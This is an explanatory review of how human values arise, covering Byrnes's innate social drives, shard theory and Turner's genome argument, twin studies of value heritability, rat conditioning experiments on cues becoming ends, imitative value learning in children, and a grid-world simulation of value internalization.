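Sarma and Hay think that human values consist of these mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. If so, many apparent conflicts of value may be disagreements about how to satisfy motives that everyone shares. In their example, one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, but the first mainly wants spice and the second wants noodles, so Thai food suits them both. Other conflicts are harder to resolve, such as when two people both want to be in charge. The list is not a complete inventory of basic values, because it covers emotions and so leaves out hunger and thirst. It also has no separate entry for approval, so a wish for approval would have to grow out of care, the pain of separation and later learning.

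Byrnes thinks people probably have dozens of innate drives, some of them specifically social. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he distinguishes drives from desires. A drive is a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, two old regions deep in the brain, that produces reward under certain conditions. A desire is a learned concept that seems good because it was active just before a reward. In the online discussion of *The heritability of human values*, a 2022 essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, Byrnes argues that a person may like a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour and thousands of other things without having a gene for each. He guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

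Shard theorists could accept those proportions. They disagree with Byrnes mainly about whether the innate part is crude, and that disagreement matters most for social values.

Even an innate reward may need some learning before it guides behaviour well. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed some of them until they were full. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones when the lever delivered nothing, but stopped after a few trials when it delivered food. They had only eaten this food while hungry, so they had to taste it on a full stomach to learn that it was worth little to them in that state.

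### Can genes make people fear death?

Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot directly produce a fear of death, even though an innate one would help people survive. A newborn has no concept of death. She forms one years later, and which neurons represent it depends on how her brain has developed and what she has learned. To make her afraid whenever she thought about death, an inborn circuit would have to connect to those neurons, and genes cannot specify a connection to neurons whose location is unpredictable.

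Turner compares this to an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. Before training, the engineer does not know which of the system's internal numbers will stand for trees, so cannot write a rule that counts the trees the system believes there are. By the same argument, people have no inborn circuit that detects thoughts about their family, cheating on a partner or someone's status.

Turner makes an exception for the senses. The nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places, so genes could build a detector for cute faces and connect it to reward. The argument is also consistent with an innate dislike of pain or of gasping for breath, and a child with that dislike might come to fear death once she learns what death is.

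Miller objects that the same reasoning would show that genes cannot build a heart or a retina, since nothing copies the finished organ back into DNA. Pope replies that shard theorists make the narrower claim that an inborn circuit has trouble finding a particular concept within what the brain has learned. Pope is right about this, because genes can build a heart without finding anything the brain has learned.

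A better objection is that concepts may settle in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. Turner answers that the brains of people blind from birth are organized very differently. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people represent the concept of a person would fail in a blind person, yet blind people care about others. This counts against circuits that rely on a fixed location, but there are other ways to locate a concept.

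Readers of Turner's essay suggested several ways genes could influence what people value. Genes could supply a rough detector that attaches itself, early in life, to whatever the brain is learning about at the time. Imprinting seems to work like this. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother but can be a person. Genes could also work through the body. When someone recognises a lion, the body releases stress hormones, and the brain senses the change. Animals had systems for regulating their bodies long before they had brains that form concepts, so genes could attach value to bodily states and leave the brain to learn what causes them. Or genes could direct attention. If people look harder at shapes like snakes and spiders, they will learn to fear those more easily than other things.

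Drives can also mature late. Byrnes points out that sex drive rises at puberty through development, not learning. By then an adolescent already has concepts of other people, and the new reward can attach to those concepts even though no gene specified where in the brain they would form. A value that first appears at fourteen may therefore owe as much to genes as one present at birth.

The genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each makes 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, or more than 16,000 for every bit. But a short program can produce a large and intricate pattern, and a few thousand lines of code for innate drives would fit easily into 6 billion bits.

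These replies mostly accept that genes act through fairly simple signals. With enough such signals, people might come to love their families or fear strangers almost as reliably as if genes had specified those values. Turner's argument limits how genes can shape values much more than it limits which values people end up with.

### Sympathy and approval as rewards

In his most detailed proposal, Byrnes says he thinks a single circuit produces four kinds of social reward. Suppose a woman notices how another person feels. The kind of reward she gets depends on whether her brain treats that person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the person is thinking about her.

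| | Not thinking about her | Thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: she is pleased when they are happy and upset when they suffer | Approval Reward: she is pleased when they like or admire her and upset when they don't |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: she is pleased when they suffer | Provocation Reward: she is inclined to pick a fight |

The strength of the reward depends on her bodily arousal, which reflects how important the other person seems to her. In simplified notation:

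reward = arousal × friendship × feeling

Friendship runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a close friend, and feeling is how happy or unhappy the other person seems. As an invented example, suppose a woman's arousal is 1 and the other person's feeling is −5. Her reward is −4 if the other person is a friend (friendship 0.8), −0.5 if they are a near-stranger (0.1), and +3 if they are an enemy (−0.6). If her arousal were 0.5, each reward would be half as large.

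A woman can feel bad just from believing that her friend is suffering, without seeing it. Turner argues that genes cannot locate such a belief, which makes her reaction hard to explain. Byrnes answers with the example of a spider. Genes could build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for a spider that is somewhere in the room. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, the woman could close her eyes and soon learn that unseen spiders are fine.

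Byrnes suggests that a learned predictor sits between a person's thoughts and the innate circuit. It learns which thoughts occur when a spider is in view, and then produces real punishment when she has similar thoughts without seeing one. A predictor that has learned from a friend's presence could likewise respond when she merely thinks of him. Genes would not have to specify where any concept is stored in the brain. But something must limit how the predictor learns, or it would learn to distinguish seeing a spider from only suspecting one, and would stop responding to the suspicion.

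Sympathy does not always lead to help. A person who finds a friend's suffering unpleasant can relieve the feeling by helping him, but she can also look away, persuade herself that he is fine, or start to see him as unimportant, as an enemy or as less than a person. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. He thinks approval is part of the explanation, because people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion.

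Approval Reward would also explain why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire. In Byrnes's example, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Because thoughts can produce reward, people don't have to wait for praise. When the woman gives money to a stranger, she can picture a friend finding out and immediately feel a weaker version of the pleasure that the friend's approval would give her. Byrnes suggests that people may do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and that the feeling is sometimes called pride.

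The figure is a guess, but the mechanism would let reward-based theories explain why someone follows a rule when praise is far off or will never come. In the three-level vocabulary, following the rule "be generous" would still bring that person a basic value when nobody is watching.

Approval may also affect which desires people regard as their own. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers, he will think of walking as what he really wants and of reading as a bad habit. If they admired readers instead, he would think the opposite. Byrnes's explanation is that when people think about themselves, they imagine how they look to others, so a desire that others admire feels better on reflection. An innate reward could thus lead to an ultimate value whose content comes from culture.

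Alice is alone in a foreign hotel with a food that her community forbids. Byrnes expects a person in her position to feel at least some reluctance to eat it in the short term, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which somebody found out. Being sure that nobody will know does not remove the feeling at once, just as someone sitting on a box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious even when they know it is sealed. If Alice refuses the food, wanting approval could still be her motive, even though nobody is there to give it.

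Byrnes calls the proposal speculative and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the neurons that would mark someone as friend or enemy. Its main attraction is that one mechanism would explain many familiar kinds of behaviour. Byrnes suspects that low bodily arousal is the root cause of sociopathy. If so, the proposal predicts that sociopaths should feel little sympathy and care little for approval, but get as hungry as anyone else.

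### Can approval start a norm?

Approval can explain why people keep a norm that others already admire, but it is less clear how approval could start one. One reader raised this problem about punishment. Suppose people value honesty but nobody has ever punished a liar. A man who scolds a liar cannot expect approval, because nobody has learned to see scolding as a sign that he values honesty. If approval were the only motive, nobody would scold first, so people would have no examples to learn from.

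Byrnes replied that punishment could begin for other reasons. For example, one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi, and their parents have to pick one. Each sister makes the other's evening worse, so each starts to treat the other a little like an enemy and gets angry. Everyone gradually learns that people get angry at anyone whose actions they dislike. A boy who admires an honest girl can then get angry at a liar and expect her to conclude that he values honesty too. The reader found this explanation plausible.

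The reply shows how punishment might start, but approval does not determine which norms people enforce. Byrnes accepts that people can come to care about almost anything, from honesty to baggy jeans, because others do. Explaining why so many societies value honesty requires something more, such as sympathy for people hurt by lies or the practical benefits of trust.

### What twin studies of values measure

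Miller criticises shard theory by pointing to differences between people. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that genetic differences account for:

h² = V(genes) / V(total)

Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins share their upbringing to the same extent, any extra similarity between identical twins comes from genes. A rough estimate is then:

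h² ≈ 2 × (r₁ − r₂)

Twin studies roughly estimate the share of variation in a value that comes from genetic differences as 2(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, surveyed 399 pairs of German twins and their parents. For self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), the correlations were 0.38 for identical twins and 0.19 for same-sex fraternal twins, which gives a rough estimate of 0.38. Their fuller model, which also used the parents' answers, gave 0.39.

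Miller cites a meta-analysis that found an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 human traits, and a review that puts the heritability of political values at about 0.40. Studies of children's values mostly give lower figures. In *Values in Middle Childhood* (Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, 2015), seven-year-old Israeli twins sorted cartoons of things that might matter to them, such as helping others. *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values* (Knafo and Spinath) was the first twin study of children's values. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviews all the twin studies of values published by then.

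| Study | Twins | Share of variation due to genes |
|---|---|---|
| Kandler and colleagues | 399 German pairs aged 7 to 11 | 26% on average, from 0% for security to 47% for achievement |
| Uzefovsky and colleagues | 174 Israeli pairs aged 7 | 29% for concern for others, 47% for power and achievement, 31% for tradition and security, 0% for openness to change |
| Knafo and Spinath | 271 German pairs aged 7 to 11 | 28 to 55% for two broad dimensions |
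| *Beyond culture and the family* | Review of published studies | 24.5 to 85.7% where the estimate was significant |

Upbringing explains surprisingly little of the variation. Kandler and colleagues found that parents' influence through the environment accounted for about 1 per cent, and other surroundings that twins share for about 7 per cent. About 65 per cent came from measurement error and experiences that twins do not share, such as having different friends. Correcting for measurement error lowered that figure to 50 per cent and raised the genetic share from 26 to 37 per cent. Personality shows a similar pattern. *Missing compared to what?* reports that Eaves and colleagues found a genetic component in all four traits they measured, and no sign of an effect from shared upbringing.

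These figures do not rule out parental influence. If nearly all parents teach their children to be kind, their teaching can raise everyone's kindness without creating differences between families. In the German study, both parents and children rated benevolence high and power low. Two siblings may also respond differently to the same parent, and a child's inborn temperament may affect how adults treat her. The method partly counts the effects of that treatment as genetic. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* adds that in one model of family resemblance, the effects of culture can resemble those of genes so closely that only data from separated families, such as adoptive ones, can distinguish them. Kandler and colleagues instead studied twins who grew up together.

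### Why a heritable value need not be hard-wired

Miller's list of heritable traits includes voter turnout, though people presumably have no inborn circuit for voting. Genes may affect such traits indirectly, by making someone more sociable or more anxious. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) provides some evidence of this. It found that a score adding up many genetic variants linked to neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, was associated with people's priorities across the whole of Schwartz's circle of values. A child who worries a lot may find safety more rewarding than other children do, and so learn to value it more.

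An innate value can also have a heritability of zero if everyone has it to the same degree. Avoiding harm looks like one of the most innate motives, yet in the German study genes explained none of the variation in how much people valued security. The questionnaire measured security partly by how hard someone tries to avoid getting sick.

Pope replied to Miller that he had expected genes to explain about half of the variation in values. He said shard theory is a claim about how genes affect values, not how much. If people's simple reward circuits differ, learning could turn those differences into heritable differences in complex values. Pope cites the domestication of foxes, which he thinks required variation in the animals' reward circuits.

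Miller also argues that shard theory implies that genes should matter less as people gain experience, but heritability often rises with age. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. In a study by Button and colleagues, which Uzefovsky and colleagues cite, the heritability of religious values rose from 29 per cent in adolescence to 41 per cent in young adulthood.

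Byrnes finds it unsurprising that the influence of genes grows as people grow up, if people learn from reward. A girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing cannot adopt them before she hears of them. As she gets older, she encounters more people and ideas, and keeps the ones that suit her. A theory of learning can therefore predict the growing influence of genes, provided that people's innate rewards differ.

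Twin studies are evidence against the idea that everyone has the same reward function and that all differences in values come from experience. They are also evidence against the idea that children's values differ mainly because their parents teach them different things. They complicate Rigoli's prediction that people who grow up in similar conditions will arrive at similar ultimate values, since twins in the same home can differ considerably.

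### Helpfulness and curiosity in young children

Rigoli gives more direct evidence for innate social values. In every culture that researchers have investigated, very young children help others without prompting and seek closeness, shared attention and collaboration with adults. Because societies differ in what they praise, praise is a less likely explanation for behavior found in all of them. But even very young children have received months of care, during which they have seen an adult's face before getting food or comfort thousands of times. They could have learned to like people this way, and this learned liking would also appear in every culture, since babies everywhere depend on adults.

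Behaviour that appears early in life can still be the result of earlier development. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* mentions an old dispute about why chicks peck almost as soon as they hatch. Konrad Lorenz called the pecking innate, but Lehrman pointed to research by Kuo, who had traced it to movements that develop inside the egg. Calling a behaviour innate can lead people to stop looking for its causes too soon.

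Rigoli also counts curiosity as innate, because very young children often pursue novelty and surprise when these bring no other benefit. But Panksepp's seeking system drives exploration of all kinds, including the search for food, so on his account curiosity may not be a separate basic value. Active inference treats reducing uncertainty as part of how people choose in general.

Children might learn curiosity rather than be born with it, because exploring often leads to food, toys or attention. Babies must explore a little before they can be rewarded for it, but random movement might be enough. An experimenter could show infants new patterns that never lead to any other reward, and see whether they lose interest in new patterns altogether. If they kept looking at each new one, novelty would probably be rewarding in itself, though some of their interest might carry over from new things that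 had led to rewards at home.

### Old instincts and abstract values

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, August 2026) gives an evolutionary reason to expect many innate values. Natural selection eliminates animals that eat poison, but an animal that spits out bitter berries avoids being poisoned. Its dislike of bitterness is what the psychologist Donald Campbell called a vicarious selector, an internal substitute for natural selection. Each selector sometimes fails, as when poisonous fruit tastes sweet, so evolution has kept adding others.

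The later selectors tend to be more abstract and work further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull away from a thorn, while seeing a thorn bush lets it avoid the thorns. In people, learned concepts, reasoning and social norms serve a similar function. Heylighen thinks the brain never combines all these selectors into a single score, and that even the sense of beauty or fairness is rooted in instincts too old for people to explain fully.

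Like the three-level model, this hierarchy runs from bodily feelings to social norms, but Heylighen supports it with general reasoning about evolution rather than new evidence about which values are innate. Saying that fairness is rooted in instinct could mean that people have an innate sense of fairness, or that they learn to value it because of sympathy and approval. If a young child objected to an unfair division even when nobody else minded it or would know about it, that would be some evidence for an innate sense.

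## Whether predictors of reward become ends in themselves

If a sense of fairness is innate, no earlier reward is needed to explain it. But nobody is born wanting banknotes or a doctorate, so people who want them for their own sake must have learned to. Rigoli and the shard theorists both think people learn this through reward, so that whatever reliably leads to good outcomes comes to seem good in itself. If they are wrong, the middle level of the hierarchy contains only predictions of reward, and a man who stays generous after generosity has stopped being rewarded may just not have noticed the change yet.

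### Mill's money and Allport's sailor

John Stuart Mill relied on this idea in *Utilitarianism* (1861) to defend his claim that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. Money is useful only for what it buys, yet many people want to have it more than they want to spend it, and some want it more and more as they lose interest in everything it could buy. Mill's explanation was that money starts as a means to happiness and becomes, for these people, a part of it. He thought virtue could develop in the same way. For example, a child might tell the truth to avoid punishment and grow into an adult who is unhappy whenever she lies.

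Mill distinguished wanting something for its own sake from doing it out of habit. He observed that people keep doing things from habit after they have stopped wanting them, and he did not think habit made those things good.

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport named the idea the functional autonomy of motives. He thought most adult motives grow out of earlier needs but no longer depend on them. One of his examples is a sailor who first goes to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea years later, when he is a rich banker.

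Allport gave many examples but said little about how a means becomes an end, and his examples can be explained more simply. The former sailor who is now a banker may miss the company and the open air, which were rewards all along. He has also never worked at sea without pay, so nothing has corrected what he learned there. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a cue's value changes only on trials when the cue appears. An untested value could therefore last for decades without being an end.

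### Working for a cue after its food has gone bad

Rigoli's main evidence that ends can be learned is a study by Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*. Rats first saw a visual cue followed by sugar water. The experimenters then gave them sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them ill and put them off the sugar water. Finally, the rats got a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. If they had wanted the cue only for the sake of the sugar water, they should have left the lever alone, but they pressed it.

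Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, repeated the experiment with 11 rats. A 30-second cue came before three flavoured sugar pellets. One group then received injections that made them ill after eating the pellets, over two or three sessions, until they refused them. The other group received the same injections but ate the pellets on different days. In the test, one lever or chain turned on the pellet cue for a second, and another turned on a control cue. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats responded more for the pellet cue (p = 0.043), with no significant difference between the groups. An experiment this small could have missed a moderate difference, but a second experiment with 12 healthy rats gave the same result.

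That second experiment also included 12 rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain. These rats learned as well as the others that the cue predicted pellets, but they would not work to get the cue, so an animal can evidently know what a cue predicts without wanting the cue itself.

Burke and colleagues then asked what makes a cue worth working for. They used two flavours that the rats liked equally, such as banana and grape. Suppose light A comes before banana pellets and light B before grape ones. The experimenters then play a new sound, X, with A and another, Y, with B, and give banana pellets both times. Blocking, the effect that Kamin found, should stop X from gaining anything, because A already predicts banana. It should also stop Y from gaining value, because B predicts grape, which the rats like just as much, but they can still learn that Y predicts banana.

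The five rats given this training worked about as hard for Y as for A, and harder for either than for X. If the blocking succeeded, Y had little stored value, so the rats must have worked for it because it brought a particular food to mind. In a further experiment, healthy rats stopped working for such a cue once the food was worthless. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex would not work for it in the first place, though they still worked for an ordinary cue. Rigoli discusses the same group's 2008 paper on this region and concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex matters when an animal wants a cue as a means to food, but not when it wants the cue as an end.

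An ordinary cue therefore seems to appeal to the rat both because it reminds the rat of a specific food and because it produces a general good feeling. Only the first appeal disappears when the food goes bad.

### An end or an outdated estimate?

Rigoli's evidence for a learned end is the cue's remaining appeal, but a temporal-difference learner would behave the same way without having such an end. Suppose its reward function gives the cue 0, but it has stored a value of 9 for the cue from when pellets followed it. The first time a press makes the cue appear, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1, and the learner presses more. Becoming ill from the pellets somewhere else does not change this stored value, so the rats may have been working from an outdated estimate.

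Rigoli considers a related objection, that stored values by definition have no place in a reward function, and calls it too strict. He argues that if a reward function can be learned at all, some learned values must attach to things themselves, as stored values do. This is a reasonable way to use the words, but an outdated estimate and an entry in the reward function lead to different behaviour later. If the cue keeps appearing without pellets, an outdated estimate should fall to 0, whereas the value of a cue with an entry of 3 in the reward function should stop falling at 3.

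Balleine's experiment on hunger suggests another reason for caution. His well-fed rats kept pressing for food because they had not yet learned that it was worth less to them when they were full, not because they had come to value it regardless of hunger. Burke's rats had learned that the pellets were bad, since they refused them by the end of their training. But they learned this in their home cages and may not have expected the pellets to be bad in the test chamber too.

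The amount of training may also matter. Rigoli notes that after long training, animals tend to keep performing an action after its reward has lost its value, while after short training they tend to stop. Nobody has yet checked whether the amount of training has the same effect when animals work for a cue.

### Predictors of predictors

Many human ends are several steps away from anything innately pleasant. A good school report leads to a university place, which leads to a job, which leads to money. If reward explains why people want all of these, things that predict reward must be able to pass their value on to whatever predicts them.

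In a 1980 study of second-order conditioning that Rigoli describes, Rescorla taught animals that a visual cue came before food. He then played a tone before the visual cue, without food, and the animals began to respond to the tone as well. After he made the food worthless, they stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. This is surprising because the tone was connected with food only through the visual cue. Rigoli concludes that the visual cue was partly a means to food and partly an end, and that the tone was entirely an end.

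An earlier experiment by Holland and Rescorla, which *SSCC TD* describes and simulates, had a similar design. Rats saw a light 84 times, paired with food in two of the three groups, and were then presented with a click and the light 16 times each. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain why the click gains value, because it updates values only from actual outcomes and no food came. Temporal-difference learning can explain it, because it also updates values when its own predictions improve. The next table uses invented numbers to follow a tone that comes just before a light, with a learning rate of 0.2 and γ of 0.9. The light starts with a value of 9 and loses a fifth of its value each time because no food follows it.

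| Pairing | Light before | Tone before | Error when the light appears | Tone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 8.10 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 7.20 | 1.62 | 4.86 | 2.59 |
| 3 | 5.76 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 3.11 |
| 4 | 4.61 | 3.11 | 1.04 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 3.69 | 3.32 | 0.00 | 3.32 |

The tone loses value from the sixth pairing on, and is down to 0.91 after the sixteenth. If the light had become an end in itself, worth 9, the tone's value would keep rising towards 8.1. If predictors don't become ends in themselves, each link in a chain from school report to money would need an occasional real reward to keep its value.

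These calculations explain why the animals kept responding to the tone after the food went bad, because nothing had changed the tone's stored value. But they also predict continued responding to the visual cue, which stopped. To explain this, we have to suppose that the visual cue made the animals think of food, while the tone mainly produced a feeling. Holland later used this difference to study what animals had learned. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* reports that he took responses from hungry animals as a sign of a direct link with food, and responses from full ones as a sign of a second-order link. Changes in training affected the two kinds of response in largely opposite ways, so his method seems to have separated two kinds of learning about the same cue.

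The farther cue does not always keep its effect. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* cites a study in which lowering the value of a reward also reduced responding to a cue that had never been directly paired with it. *Second-Order Conditioning in Humans* also reports mixed results in people. One experiment found that people's ratings of what the farther cue caused stayed the same after the nearer cue had stopped predicting anything. Another found that the farther cue's effect weakened. Two more found that people's skin still reacted to the farther cue, but neither had a comparison group, so the reaction might have been stronger if the nearer cue had remained predictive.

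Even when the response persists, it may not show that the animal values the tone. The tone might trigger a movement, such as going to the food cup, that the animal used to make when it saw the visual cue. It would be much better evidence if the animal worked to hear the tone after the food had gone bad, but Rigoli notes that nobody has tested this.

### Learning what to avoid

Many ultimate values are prohibitions, so the theory also needs learned punishments. Rigoli cites evidence that rats avoid a lever if pressing it produces a cue for electric shock, and that people in a gambling task avoid options that come with a cue for punishment. In another experiment, rats learned that one cue predicted a shock and that a second cue predicted the first. The experimenters then showed the first cue without shocks until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats still reacted to the second.

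Cues can also gain or lose value by signaling that something will not happen. Animals prefer options that produce a signal when no shock is coming, and pigeons avoid a signal that no food is coming. Someone might come to value honesty this way, because telling the truth means not having to worry about being caught in a lie. But experimenters have not shown that animals still want the safety signal once there are no more shocks, so they may value it only as a means.

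### Salt-starved rats and a cue they had always disliked

Animals can still want a predictor after its reward has gone bad. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, studied the opposite case, in which animals suddenly want something that has never predicted anything good.

Each of 12 rats had a tube that delivered liquid into its mouth. When one metal lever slid into the cage with a sound, the rat received water about three times as salty as the sea, which it found disgusting. Another lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing against the opposite wall.

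The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies react as if they were badly short of salt, which laboratory rats normally never are. The next day the salt lever appeared again, without the salt water. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and gnawed it, and pushed it down over ten times more than on any previous day. More than 80 per cent also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when they taste something sweet. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Five days later, with their salt levels back to normal, they were partly avoiding the salt lever again, although they had not tasted the very salty water since the day of the test.

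Stored values alone cannot explain why the rats, once they needed salt, approached the lever before it was paired with salt water again. If the salt water was worth −10 to them at first, the lever's value would have been very close to −10 after 50 pairings. Needing salt would make the salt water good, say +10, but the rats could only update the lever's value by tasting the salt again. With a learning rate of 0.2, its value would go from −10 to −6, −2.8, −0.24 and then 1.81, so the rats should have avoided the lever until the fourth new pairing.

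Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula in which the value of a cue depends partly on the animal's current condition. In simplified notation:

V(now) = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is what the animal has learned about the cue, V(next) is the value of what comes later, and κ (kappa) is the current state of the body and brain. If nothing has changed since training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value does not change. Suppose r is −2, V(next) is 0 and the need for salt raises κ to 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the value of the lever is −2 + 3 = 1, and the rat approaches it.

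The formula does not specify which cues κ affects. If κ applied to every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would also gain 3, but the rats still ignored that lever. The need for salt must therefore be linked to the salt lever in particular, and only the rat's memory that this lever comes before a salty taste could link them. Robinson and Berridge say this too. On their account, the rat remembers the taste itself as well as how bad it was, and its brain works out a new value for the taste when the lever appears.

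Model-based learning in its usual form would not explain the result either, because all these rats had learned about very salty water was that it was disgusting. Earlier studies found that rats short of salt often fail to perform an action that used to bring them salt until they have tasted it again in that state. This resembles Balleine's finding about food. The same rat might therefore approach a cue for salt at once but still need a taste before working for it. However, another study found that such rats do press a lever more if it has a distinctive association with salt, so the division is not perfect.

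Mill's distinction between means and ends does not fit the salt lever well. Gnawing metal brings no salt, so the lever was not useful as a means, but the rats wanted it only while their bodies needed salt, so it was not a lasting end either. Some contextual values may likewise be desires that the brain produces on the spot from a memory and a present need, without storing them as values. For example, a person who has always hated coffee could find the smell attractive the first morning they are desperate to stay awake.

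It is unclear how far the salt result applies to other values. Rats probably have an inborn response to salt that can be ready before they first need salt, but people may have no similar response to money or honesty. The illness experiments changed the value of food by teaching rats to associate it with illness, not by changing what their bodies needed.

### Taking over other people's ends

Conditioning would be a slow way to learn to value everything that people in a society care about. Children also watch what others want. Rigoli proposes that someone who infers what another person is pursuing may adopt it as an end of their own, which he calls imitative incentive learning. A value acquired this way would not depend on reward in that person's own life. He reviews several kinds of experiment for evidence of it.

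In one of Albert Bandura's studies, children watched a film in which somebody attacked a doll and was then rewarded or punished. Those who saw the reward were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who had seen no film, and those who saw the punishment were less aggressive. Rigoli thinks the children probably learned only what aggression leads to, and so acquired a new means but no new end. In another of Bandura's studies, children copied an aggressive adult who was neither rewarded nor punished. They might have adopted the wish to damage the doll, but they might also have been copying movements automatically or trying to be like the adult.

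In a 1976 study by Arenson, some children watched others perform a correct action, see a visual cue and then get a reward. The observers later worked for the cue even without the reward, as did children who had received the reward directly. This seems similar to Parkinson's result, except that the observers learned by watching. But Arenson didn't make the reward worthless before the test, so the children may have worked for the cue because they still connected it with the reward.

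Studies of goal contagion test whether reading about someone with a goal makes people pursue it too. Aarts and colleagues found in 2004 that people worked harder for money after reading about a character who was trying to earn some, but only if they already cared about money. The story seems to have reminded them of an end they already had. Rigoli points out that the lack of effect on everyone else counts slightly against his proposal. A later meta-analysis found the evidence for goal contagion inconclusive.

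Garvert and colleagues (2015) had participants choose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. The participants then made the same kind of choice for another person and learned after each one what that person preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the other person's. Rigoli notes that learning they had chosen correctly could have worked as praise, so ordinary reward might explain the change. The study would be weak evidence for new ends in any case, because participants wanted the rewards from the start and only changed how long they were willing to wait for them.

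In a study by Najar and colleagues (2020), participants chose between two symbols, each of which paid out money with some probability, and sometimes watched another person choose without seeing the outcome. They became more likely to choose what the other person had chosen, as if its value had risen. But they knew that the symbols led to money, so they may have assumed that the other person knew which one paid better.

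### Why did the children want the disc?

Rigoli finds the most convincing evidence in a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek. Children aged three to five did a task in which each correct answer earned them a plastic disc, but the discs did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs while doing a task, without being able to see what those children did. When the first group did another task for discs, their performance improved. Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end in itself, because the children had never seen it lead to anything else they wanted.

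The design does exclude some other explanations. The disc cannot have helped just by showing the children when they were right, since it had done that from the beginning. Unlike the symbols in Najar's study, it did not lead to money.

It does not exclude social approval. A child who sees other children being given discs may conclude that children get discs for doing well, or that the adults consider the discs important. She would then take the next disc she earns as a sign that someone is pleased with her. She may also want to keep up with the others, in which case she values her place in the group. In both cases, the disc would be a means to something Rigoli counts as a basic value.

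Rigoli says that people who are told to pursue something may do so to win approval, and that no experiment has ruled this out. The same caution should apply to the discs. He also discusses the theory that people imitate others to bond with them, and sets it aside for cases where the imitator is alone. But the children in the disc study were not alone, since they earned their discs by giving correct answers to somebody.

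A better test would make approval worthless, as lithium chloride does to food. After watching the other children, each child could play alone with a machine that gave out discs, and would have to leave the discs behind without anyone knowing how many she had earned. If she still worked for them, approval from others would be a less likely explanation, though Byrnes's Approval Reward would let her enjoy imagining that approval. The experimenters could also vary which children she watched. If discs became attractive only when children she liked had received them, a wish to belong would be a more likely explanation than a general tendency to adopt other people's ends.

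Rigoli suggests that imitative incentive learning evolved because people who share ends can cooperate to reach them. This works for ends that everyone can enjoy together, such as a safe village. But if two children learn from each other to want the same disc, they are more likely to fight over it.

### A caregiver who leaves

Even if approval explains why children pick up values, it is unclear why they keep them after the people who approved have gone. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studies this problem with computer simulations. The learner moves around a grid of 25 squares, three of them blocked, and has 20 steps to find a green square. It loses 0.045 for each move forward. A simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 for reaching the green square, which is the only positive reward.

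If the green square is three moves away, the learner gains 0.4 − 0.135 = 0.265 by going there. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 rounds, and the learner then loses 0.135 on the same trip because it receives nothing at the square. An ordinary reinforcement learner quickly stopped going there.

The researchers then gave the learner a second network, which they call an internal social reward model. While the caregiver is present, this network learns to predict how much reward the caregiver will give for each action in each situation. When the caregiver is absent, its predictions serve as the reward:

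U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

U is the total reward, Rₑ is what the environment provides (here only the cost of moving), Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the learner's internal reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With the internal reward added, the learner kept reaching the green square as often as if the caregiver had stayed. After training on grids with one blocked square, it also learned to handle grids with five, guided only by its internal reward, and did about as well as a learner whose caregiver was still present.

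When the researchers trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the learner earned more and more internal reward after the caregiver left, but reached the green square less often. In one example, the learner went round in loops that the internal model wrongly scored as good. A child who has seen too little of what her parents care about might similarly hold on to a distorted version of it, and tidy her room by hiding everything under the bed.

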